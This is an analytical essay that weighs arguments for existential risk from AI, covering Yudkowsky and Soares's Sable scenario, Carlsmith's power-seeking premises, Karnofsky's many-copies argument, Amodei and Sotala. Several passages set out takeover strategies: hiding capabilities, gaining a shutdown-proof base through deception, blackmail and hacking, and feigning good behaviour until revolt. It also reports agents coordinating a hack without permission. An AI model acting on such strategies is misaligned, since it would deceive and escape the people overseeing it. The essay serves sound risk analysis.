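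A well-meaning AI that makes mistakes is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that has, among billions of other preferences, a small one for free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same best day endlessly. They don't predict any of these outcomes, and expect the values of real AIs to be much further from human values.

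Several of these futures would be existential catastrophes in which nobody dies early, so they support the book's warning better than its title's claim that everyone would die. They also require a very capable AI. A well-meaning AI's misunderstanding becomes permanent only if the AI can stop people from correcting it, so good intentions reduce the danger much more at low levels of capability than at high ones. An obedient AI poses a separate danger, because someone could use it to cause harm intentionally.

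### How capable Sable is

The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that the company Galvanic builds in the near future. *Resources for Part II* describes the story as one of many possible paths, not a prediction. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling of the story, collects the passages on what Sable can do.

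At the start, Sable resembles the reasoning models of 2025 with three improvements. It has a lasting memory, it reasons in vectors (long strings of numbers) instead of words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 graphics chips, and it produces more than a trillion vectors. If each vector carried only as much meaning as one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. The book likens Sable running at this scale to 200,000 brains that share their memories, which is close to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence.

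At this stage, Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but it chooses not to because the proof would attract attention. In the story, mathematical skill alone is not enough for a takeover, and Sable also has to act on its own behalf over a long period.

In the second stage, many copies of Sable are working in the world. They build a version that specialises in biomedicine and develop drugs and viruses, and a global pandemic follows. Sable is now better than human experts in several fields, but it cannot improve itself much. It becomes vastly superintelligent and builds molecular machines only in the third stage, after it has control of the planet. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by a researcher at MIRI, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way on purpose, to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

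In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the scenario an especially slow one. If Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story could have gone straight from the first stage to the third. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they say a story with one AI was easier to write, but they deny that the danger requires a single dominant system. So in their story, humanity loses control to an AI well short of the superintelligence that eventually destroys it.

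### One word, two meanings

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for existential risk, in Bostrom's version and others like it, uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the capability premise relies on general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the same sense, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is then false, because a generally intelligent machine could reconsider a foolish goal, and there is no reason to expect a machine with only instrumental intelligence to be the kind of superintelligence that escapes control.

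Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, defended the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In his view, a machine can reconsider its goals and still keep them. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible might consider caring about human welfare instead, but it would have to judge that change by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips. It may understand moral philosophy better than any human and still find no reason there to stop making paperclips.

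Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in a single, instrumental sense throughout, so the charge of equivocation doesn't apply to them. They do have to show that instrumental skill is enough to defeat people, but planning, persuasion and engineering are all forms of steering, and none of them seems to require good values. Häggström's reply is weaker for an AI that comes out of training with a jumble of half-formed preferences, because such an AI may have no settled standard to judge by. In their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a young AI's preferences would probably not survive once it began to reflect on and modify itself. That supports part of Müller and Cannon's case, but it gives no reason to expect the new goals to be kinder than the old ones.

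### Whether most goals need the same means

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, used decision theory to test the claim about resources and self-preservation. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that instrumental convergence supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

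An example shows how the third tendency works. Suppose an agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of ten. One action leads to a single outcome for certain, while another keeps the remaining nine available. The agent will take the second action nine times out of ten. Having money and energy usually keeps more outcomes available, which resembles Omohundro's point. But killing everyone rules out every future with people in it, so a preference for keeping options open does not obviously favour killing everyone.

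Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers train AIs to finish long and difficult tasks rather than picking their goals at random, and that a system that excels at such tasks will have learned to get whatever it needs. This is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about nearly all possible goals with a claim about the goals that training tends to produce. *But why would the AI kill us* explicitly limits its argument to an AI whose goals are unrelated to ours and "can be better achieved with more resources". An AI that wanted to finish one task and then stop might not have such goals. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise accept that resources can be useful for many goals but deny that every capable AI must seek power.

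### One attempt or many

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity gets only one real try at building a safe superintelligence. They conclude that the world should halt the work rather than count on further safety research to arrive in time. MIRI has drafted a treaty for such a halt. Collier argues that this argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences and never defends. If AI improves steadily, people will meet many systems that are dangerous but beatable, and can learn from them. The older case did include a sudden leap, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists Yudkowsky's 2008 writing and Bostrom's book as arguments that one was possible.

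Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on takeoff speed. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, he and Soares say their arguments require only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering until they surpass us. They add that steady progress can still have sudden effects. In a nuclear chain reaction where each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred rounds. At 1.02, they grow to about 7,200. Similarly, human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans are far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know whether AI has such a threshold or where it would be.

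*Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that having only one try does not depend on a fast takeoff. Humanity would get one chance to deflect an asteroid it had spotted late, however much it knew about spacecraft, because a miss would be final. People may learn something from weaker AIs that attempt a takeover and fail, but this would not give them practice with an AI that could succeed.

Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her claim that the book needs a full intelligence explosion. She still thought it needs a sharp break between Sable and earlier AIs, since Sable works out overnight how to do things that no earlier system had managed. Another commenter replied that Sable has the same general problem-solving ability as its predecessors, only more of it. Collier agrees that the danger is unacceptably high, but her main complaint was that the book sets out to prove that everyone will die.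 A defender of the book conceded in the same discussion that it gives no argument that this is certain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly friendly review, makes the related complaint that the book moves back and forth between claiming that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with present techniques and claiming that everyone dies if someone builds it at all.

The reply to Collier is right on the narrower point that, however gradual the progress, people will at some moment run the first AI that could take over if it tried. But they will know more by then if they have spent ten years with slightly weaker systems, and their chance of failing depends on how much more they know. If progress is gradual, the book's argument still supports expecting serious danger, but not near-certain death.

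### How much capability indifference needs

An indifferent AI has reason to kill everyone only if it can defeat people who resist and can manage without them. *But why would the AI kill us* illustrates the second condition with farm animals. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow, and the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. While an AI still needs people to run power stations and make chips, it has a selfish reason to keep some of them alive. Taking control therefore requires less capability than causing extinction does, unless the AI is reckless.

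Whether it would try at all depends on what it expects from cooperating. Suppose it values complete control at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at *c*, and has a probability *p* of success. It gains by trying when

p > c

If cooperation would give an AI a thousandth of what it wants, attacking is worthwhile even with a 0.2 percent chance of success. If cooperation would give it nine-tenths, because its goals are modest or people have made it a good offer, it does better to wait until success is more than 90 percent likely. An AI with boundless goals may therefore attack while it is still weak and lose, which would give people the kind of warning Collier hopes for. Such an early attack is less likely if the AI expects to become stronger and can safely wait.

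The book's definition compares a superintelligence with any single human, but the argument needs a comparison with everyone who might resist. An older definition on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, comes closer because it requires a superintelligence's estimates to be at least as good as those of every human and every human group. The book's definition also covers almost every domain, but Sable wins before its abilities are that broad. It needs enough skill in strategy, hacking and biology to take control, and later enough in engineering to replace human labour.

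The size of the gap is harder to pin down because "much more capable" is vague. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* reports Yudkowsky's belief that computer emulations of human geniuses could "very likely" experiment on themselves until they set off runaway self-improvement. On that view, the process could start from near the top of the human range. A MIRI paper, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, argues that an AI capable enough to do certain useful but very difficult tasks is also capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes the MIRI paper but reports quite different intuitions about which tasks people need done, and it concedes that neither side can do much better than trade comparisons.

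The gap must be large enough for the AI to take over the world, and in her comments on the reply, Collier denies that any fixed level of intelligence guarantees this. An AI might surpass human experts and still fail, because takeover also depends on the defenders. The biologists she consulted doubted that anyone, however clever, could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without many slow experiments in real laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that defences matter. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they suggest that laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA and that governments could make the internet much harder to hide in, but they expect such measures to make the world only a little safer.

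In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a scenario with no breakthrough. AI systems slowly take over more of the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and on an ordinary day the systems reach the point where they could cut humanity out if they acted together. This scenario doesn't require any single system to be a superintelligence.

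## Carlsmith's argument from planning and strategic awareness

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues for the risk of catastrophe without assuming a superintelligence. He wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and asked how likely it is that misaligned AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement and on a single actor dominating the world, and he doesn't treat a sudden takeoff as essential.

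### Three properties

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have advanced capabilities, engage in agentic planning and have strategic awareness. He calls them APS systems.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capabilities when it outperforms the best humans at certain tasks that, done well enough, bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The system must be good enough to automate these tasks almost fully, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. It doesn't have to outperform people at everything, so an AI that surpassed the best hackers and strategists but was very bad at chemistry could qualify, though it would not be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition.

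Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo does this, because it chooses its moves by modelling where they lead, but a thermostat doesn't. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner, since the model may not be writing the plan to promote any objective.

To have strategic awareness, a system must plan using models that represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could judge about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those judgements in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

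In Carlsmith's argument, instrumental convergence applies only to systems that have both planning and strategic awareness. A system that doesn't plan doesn't choose actions as means to an end, and a planner that knows only about Go cannot work out that money would help it win.

In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, one reviewer suggested a neater definition of an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that this definition would include a system that could describe how to seize power but pursued no objectives. He also measures "advanced" against the world of 2021. A system that would have been formidable then might gain little power later if everyone else had built stronger defences.

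### Six premises

Each of the premises below assumes that the earlier ones are true. The percentages are the probabilities that Carlsmith gave in April 2021.

1. By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
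4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

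This is his original figure of about 5 percent. He doubts the second premise mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning. On the third, he expects developers to struggle to control the objectives of systems they select only by behaviour, but thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal. The damage in the fourth premise equals that of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still far from humans losing control. People might respond to a disaster of that size with recalls, new laws or even a global ban. Carlsmith mentions as precedents the retreat from nuclear power after major accidents and the general avoidance of human cloning.

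Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his overall estimate. It ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when he tried low and high estimates for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Greater confidence in the first premise, that APS systems are coming, can't explain the whole increase, because certainty about it would have raised the original estimate only to 7.9 percent.

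In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it has no deadline and covers more than the six premises.

### Raising and lowering the capability premise

If the first premise required full superintelligence, it would be less likely to come true by 2070. But a superintelligence would be more likely to defeat humanity, so the fifth premise would become more probable. The reverse would happen if the first premise required only narrow expertise, such as the ability to beat the best humans at a single task that confers power.

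All the systems in the table below plan and have strategic awareness. Every row uses Carlsmith's probabilities for the second, third, fourth and sixth premises. The middle row is his original estimate, and the other two rows also include probabilities made up for illustration.

| Capability required | Feasible by 2070 | Disempowers humanity, given the earlier premises | Total | Total if disempowerment stayed at 40% |
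|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 30% | 80% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Advanced capabilities | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Narrow expertise | 95% | 30% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

Changing the capability requirement hardly moves the total probability if the first and fifth premises are both adjusted. The total should still rise a little as the requirement falls, because a superintelligence that plans and is strategically aware is also an APS system, so any catastrophe it causes counts towards the total for APS systems. Adjusting only the first premise makes the requirement seem to matter a great deal.

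The difference between the first two totals, only 0.4 percentage points here, is the risk from systems that fall short of superintelligence. But if superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070, the total for superintelligence would be 1.6 percent, and weaker systems would have to account for most of Carlsmith's 5.1 percent. Whether his conclusion needs superintelligence depends on how often weaker systems could overpower humanity, which his definition doesn't settle. He deliberately set a low capability threshold, knowing that some systems above it might pose little threat even in combination. He doubts that any such threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

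### The reviewers' estimates

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They first made estimates alone, then debated them on a shared platform and updated them in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their final medians, in order, as 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent.

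The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find it hard to make them safe. They were far less convinced that the damage would follow, and gave disempowerment a 5 percent probability, while he gave it 40 percent. They put the probability of all six premises at 1 percent. They also gave APS systems an 80 percent probability by 2070, but AGI only 40 percent. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but isn't sure they differ enough to justify that gap.

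Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the forecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on questions about the distant future is less proven, and he had already taken into account that some thoughtful people think the risk is lower. He also thinks the sixth premise is largely an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special authority. Their disagreement on that premise has little effect on the total, because replacing their 40 percent with his 95 percent raises the product of their medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. They disagree mainly about whether people could contain systems that had already done great harm.

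Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, filled in his own probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's. He arrived at 3 percent, which he later thought should be about 4, and attributed the small difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his own greater optimism about remedies.

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith had included in an appendix. Its three premises are that APS systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent.

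### Whether multiplying premises hides the danger

Soares thought even his own figure was probably too low, partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, and multiplying their cautious estimates makes the result much lower. Six premises at 99 percent each give 94 percent, but six at 90 percent give only 53 percent. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. Someone judging the fifth premise should picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and earlier safeguards have failed. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for instance if scientists build a dangerous system out of curiosity and not because of a strong incentive.

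Carlsmith accepts this last point. He treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. But he argues that with few premises it can be easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He also restated his argument with three premises, and again in terms of whether things will go well, and got about the same answer each time. He concedes that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of his original six.

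The superforecasters' answers offer some support for the objection. Their overall estimate of 1 percent is five times the product of their medians, which is the direction of error we would expect if the objection were right. But a group's medians don't have to multiply to its median overall estimate, so the gap could have another cause.

Carlsmith and Soares reached 5 and 77 percent from the same three premises, so the number of premises can't explain why they disagree so much. They may disagree partly because they had different systems in mind. Soares says he used his own concept, which covers AIs that can reason long and deeply enough to develop things like nanomachines that could kill everyone at once. A 95 percent chance of disaster is easier to defend for such systems than for everything that meets Carlsmith's definition. Carlsmith answered that takeover stories become harder to tell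 without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. He also doubted that such abilities must arrive suddenly, since the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved from there.

### Catastrophe without an AI agent

An AI could also help to cause a catastrophe without any plans or strategic awareness, if people supplied both. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had no understanding of its purpose, and its makers chose the target and worked out the strategy. A government or a small group with a much more broadly capable tool might permanently take power from everyone else. This danger could arrive sooner than the one Carlsmith describes, because it requires only the first of his three properties.

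Carlsmith doesn't deny that AI could give power to the wrong people, companies or nations, but he excludes such scenarios from his total. He concentrates on power-seeking AI because he thinks people can more easily stop other kinds of malfunction. An AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. It is like nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

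This answer is good for accidents but not for misuse, because a dictator with an obedient AI would resist. The remaining difference is that human plotters must communicate, move money and make decisions at human speed, which gives police and intelligence agencies something to detect. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that defining a risk narrowly lowers its estimate and can give readers a false sense of security unless a broader estimate accompanies it. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate excludes misuse and harm from society-wide changes in which no AI seeks power.

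A separate dispute concerns whether a very capable AI could lack planning entirely. Soares argues that an AI able to design a machine for a particular job must focus its thinking on consequences, which he counts as planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith is sympathetic but asks whether planning of this sort would extend to seeking power. A squirrel, for example, buries nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help it survive. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, uses clever strategies that wouldn't carry over to anything else. Soares agrees that a way to do world-saving engineering with such limited systems would be extremely valuable, but he doesn't expect anyone to find one.

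Parts that don't plan individually can also produce planning when combined. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive in which one system generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical. The reviewer for Open Philanthropy was more optimistic about dangers that arise only from combinations like this, partly because people could supervise the connections between the parts, and Carlsmith agreed.

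### How capable the systems must be

An APS system has to outperform the best individual humans on only some tasks that confer power, and by no particular margin. That makes its attempts to gain power worth taking seriously, but doesn't establish that they would succeed. Carlsmith points out that a system could outperform the best human workers by a wide margin and still lose to organised groups of people with the best technology, including AI systems that do what their users intend. He is also wary of inferring power from intelligence. Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

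Carlsmith compares AI systems with humanity as a whole only in the fifth premise, which concerns what all the misaligned systems can do together. Many systems could therefore satisfy it even if none of them could take over alone. How capable they must be depends on how many factories and weapons run without human labour, how easily an AI can buy or steal computing power, and how good computer security has become. For readers who want a more exact threshold, Carlsmith suggests the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise earlier.

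By 2025, Carlsmith was writing mainly about superintelligence, and he said nobody had an adequate plan for building it safely. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or to have AIs short of superintelligence solve the problem quickly. He warned that those weaker AIs might be working to undermine human control.

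## Karnofsky's argument from many human-level systems

Carlsmith's argument leaves room for many AI systems to take over together. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on that possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He agrees that an AI with Bostrom's superpowers could defeat humanity, but he thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could do so too, because there could soon be as many of them as there are people.

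Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether they would want to, and asks readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He therefore assumes the conflict of goals and argues that AI could defeat humanity and that nobody could stop it.

### From the first copy to a war

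The argument has five steps:

1. A developer trains an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training takes far more computing power than running the result, so the developer can use the same machines to run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money to pay for more machines and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there are billions of them.
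4. Some of the copies secure a base where people cannot switch them off.
5. From there they gather weapons, robots and human allies until, with help from AIs elsewhere, they can defeat everyone else.

The fourth step is Karnofsky's answer to the objection that people could unplug the servers. He describes several ways the AIs could get a base safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit people through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover, and these people could rent property and servers in their own names. The AIs could also exploit security holes in a company's systems, so that its servers seemed to be doing the company's work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. In the meantime, most would behave well, since isolated attacks would fail. Karnofsky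 compares them to a population that waits for a real chance before it revolts.

Karnofsky thinks that running only a few human-level AIs would not remove the danger, because it would leave most of the world's computing power available to any AI that escaped. That AI could copy itself onto a few hacked servers, recruit helpers and start making money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people running a trading business.

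### How many copies

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. He assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 operations, and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

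This is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one and equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

These estimates date from 2022, and Karnofsky chose them to fit an early arrival of human-level AI. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing only that figure to the central estimate would reduce the number of copies to 32 million. But he notes that using all the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his own calculation, because the training run would also be much larger.

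The calculation gives a total amount of work, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. They could also run fewer copies at higher speed, since a copy that thinks ten times faster uses about ten times the computing power.

### The calculation with 2026 figures

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 reportedly finished training in August 2022. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, starting from GPT-4, the largest runs would use about 8.5 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026 and reach Karnofsky's 10^30 in 2030, six years earlier than he assumed.

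If a training run of the 2026 size produced a human-level system, and each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the developer could run about 3 million copies for a year. That is a hundredth of his figure, but the number could grow quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product, rounded down, is tenfold growth a year in effective computing power. Without growth in spending, the rate is about fourfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. The table starts from 3 million copies and keeps the ability of each copy fixed.

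| Growth in the number of copies | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 12 million | 48 million | 192 million |
| 10 times a year | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| 25 times a year | 75 million | 1.9 billion | 47 billion |

The 25-fold rate combines 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. The tenfold figure is based partly on prices, which fell 500-fold in under three years for a given level of performance, and some of that fall reflects competition between sellers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite research implying that the efficiency of running models grows only with the square root of effective training power. Efficiency would then grow about 3.2-fold a year and the population about eightfold, so the middle row of the table is a safer guide than the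 last.

The weakest assumption in Karnofsky's argument is how much computing power each copy needs. *From AGI to ASI* warns that more advanced AIs might each need much more, and that developers might use a large share of new capacity for research instead. If a human-level copy needed a thousand times the computing power Karnofsky assumed, the developer could run 3,000 copies instead of 3 million. If that number grew tenfold a year, it would reach 3 million after three years. A higher requirement would therefore only delay Karnofsky's scenario, giving people some time to prepare, unless growth stopped. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to hit limits on electricity and other inputs after growing roughly another 10,000-fold.

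### A dispute partly about words

Karnofsky says his AIs need not be superintelligent, but Bostrom would call a large enough group of them a collective superintelligence. The initial 300 million probably would not qualify, because Bostrom requires a group to vastly outperform present-day civilization, and 300 million skilled workers would only add to its workforce. If their number grew tenfold a year, though, there would be 30 billion after two years. *From AGI to ASI* compares a superintelligence with large organisations of people, and even the first 300 million might meet that standard if they worked together well.

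Karnofsky and Bostrom disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Both expect humanity to lose to something more capable than humanity as a whole. In Karnofsky's argument, no single AI needs a decisive strategic advantage, but the AIs as a group need something close to one by the end. His argument doesn't require a single mind far beyond ours, or the rapid self-improvement that might produce one, but it does require millions of separate agents to act together.

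### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also reasons from large numbers of copies, but each of his copies is more capable than Karnofsky's human-level systems. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans, and work on its own for days or weeks. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He summarised this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

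A few million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as tens or hundreds of millions of people, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. But each of Amodei's copies would nearly meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, so the scenario doesn't show that merely human-level AIs are dangerous.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. Karnofsky thinks people should worry as soon as they accept that AIs could win, before analysing what the AIs might want. Amodei thinks the key question is whether they would choose to try. He rejects the argument that training must make AIs seek power. His reason is that real models seem to inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations instead of pursuing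 a single goal. He still considers the danger real, because training can go wrong in strange ways. For example, an AI might conclude that it is in a video game it can win only by defeating all other players.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expected the country of geniuses to arrive if existing trends held for another year or two. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was also warning about something weaker, a misaligned swarm of agents that within six to twelve months might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

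### Sotala's lower threshold

Hijacking the internet would not by itself let a swarm of AIs rule the world. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, had already argued for taking such cases seriously in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a book chapter that he summarised online in 2018. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI could have this without being able to dominate anyone afterwards. For example, an AI that destroyed civilization and itself in the same attack would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, but the outcome for people would be just as bad.

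An AI might also act against its makers before it was capable of taking over. Sotala suggests that it might only be trying to gain some independence, or to protect itself from more powerful AIs that were planning takeovers. So the timing of its first move would depend on its goals and on what rival AIs could do.

Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for the abilities that would make an AI this dangerous, and thinks they could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. How good an AI must be at biological warfare to be this dangerous, for instance, depends on how good the world's defences are. In the 2018 summary he points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal. This example shows how little intelligence a catastrophe can take, but also how much depends on access, since an AI that controls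 the weapons is more dangerous than a more intelligent one that can't reach them.

The word "disjunctive" in the chapter's title means that any one of several routes would be enough. Sotala considers single AIs that become powerful through spare hardware, greater speed or self-improvement, and groups that become powerful together. In an earlier post from 2016, he included AIs to which people gradually hand over control. If four independent routes each had a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be

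1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 percent

Adding routes raises the total probability, unlike adding premises in Carlsmith's calculation, which lowers it. But Sotala's routes aren't independent. Most require AIs with harmful goals, so reliable methods for giving AIs good goals would block several at once.

His lower threshold also supports a weaker conclusion. Sotala's example of a catastrophe is a premature attack that kills hundreds of millions of people, and humanity could recover from that. The attack would lead to an existential catastrophe only if it set off something worse or the survivors failed to rebuild.

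### Would the copies cooperate?

Karnofsky mostly assumes that the AIs would cooperate, and notes only that they would have many ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts. It is less certain that their interests would be compatible, even if they were copies of one model with the same training. Two people who each want to be king have the same ambition, which makes them rivals. Copies that each wanted to survive, or to finish their own task, could also come into conflict, while copies that all wanted the same state of the world would have little reason to fight.

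A related objection is that AIs run by different companies and governments would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, as long as the AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate. But whether they would coordinate is the point in dispute. Amodei gives a better reply. He argues that companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that most AIs may descend from a handful of base models. He adds that even a small misaligned fraction could do great harm if attack is easier than defence. Still, similar failures alone would not make rival systems coordinate.

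Large numbers also make a plot harder to keep secret. Suppose each copy that knows about a plot has an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing it. A plot known to 1,000 copies then has a 99.9 percent chance of staying secret, while one known to 300 million has practically none. The copies could avoid this problem if only a few of them knew about the plot, or if they all decided alike. In the second case, testing one copy thoroughly would reveal a lot about the rest, provided it behaved in the test as it would in a real plot.

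There is now some direct evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. This incident makes Karnofsky's assumption more plausible for agents working on related tasks, but is less informative about whether systems built by competing companies would cooperate.

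### Chips, laboratories and factories

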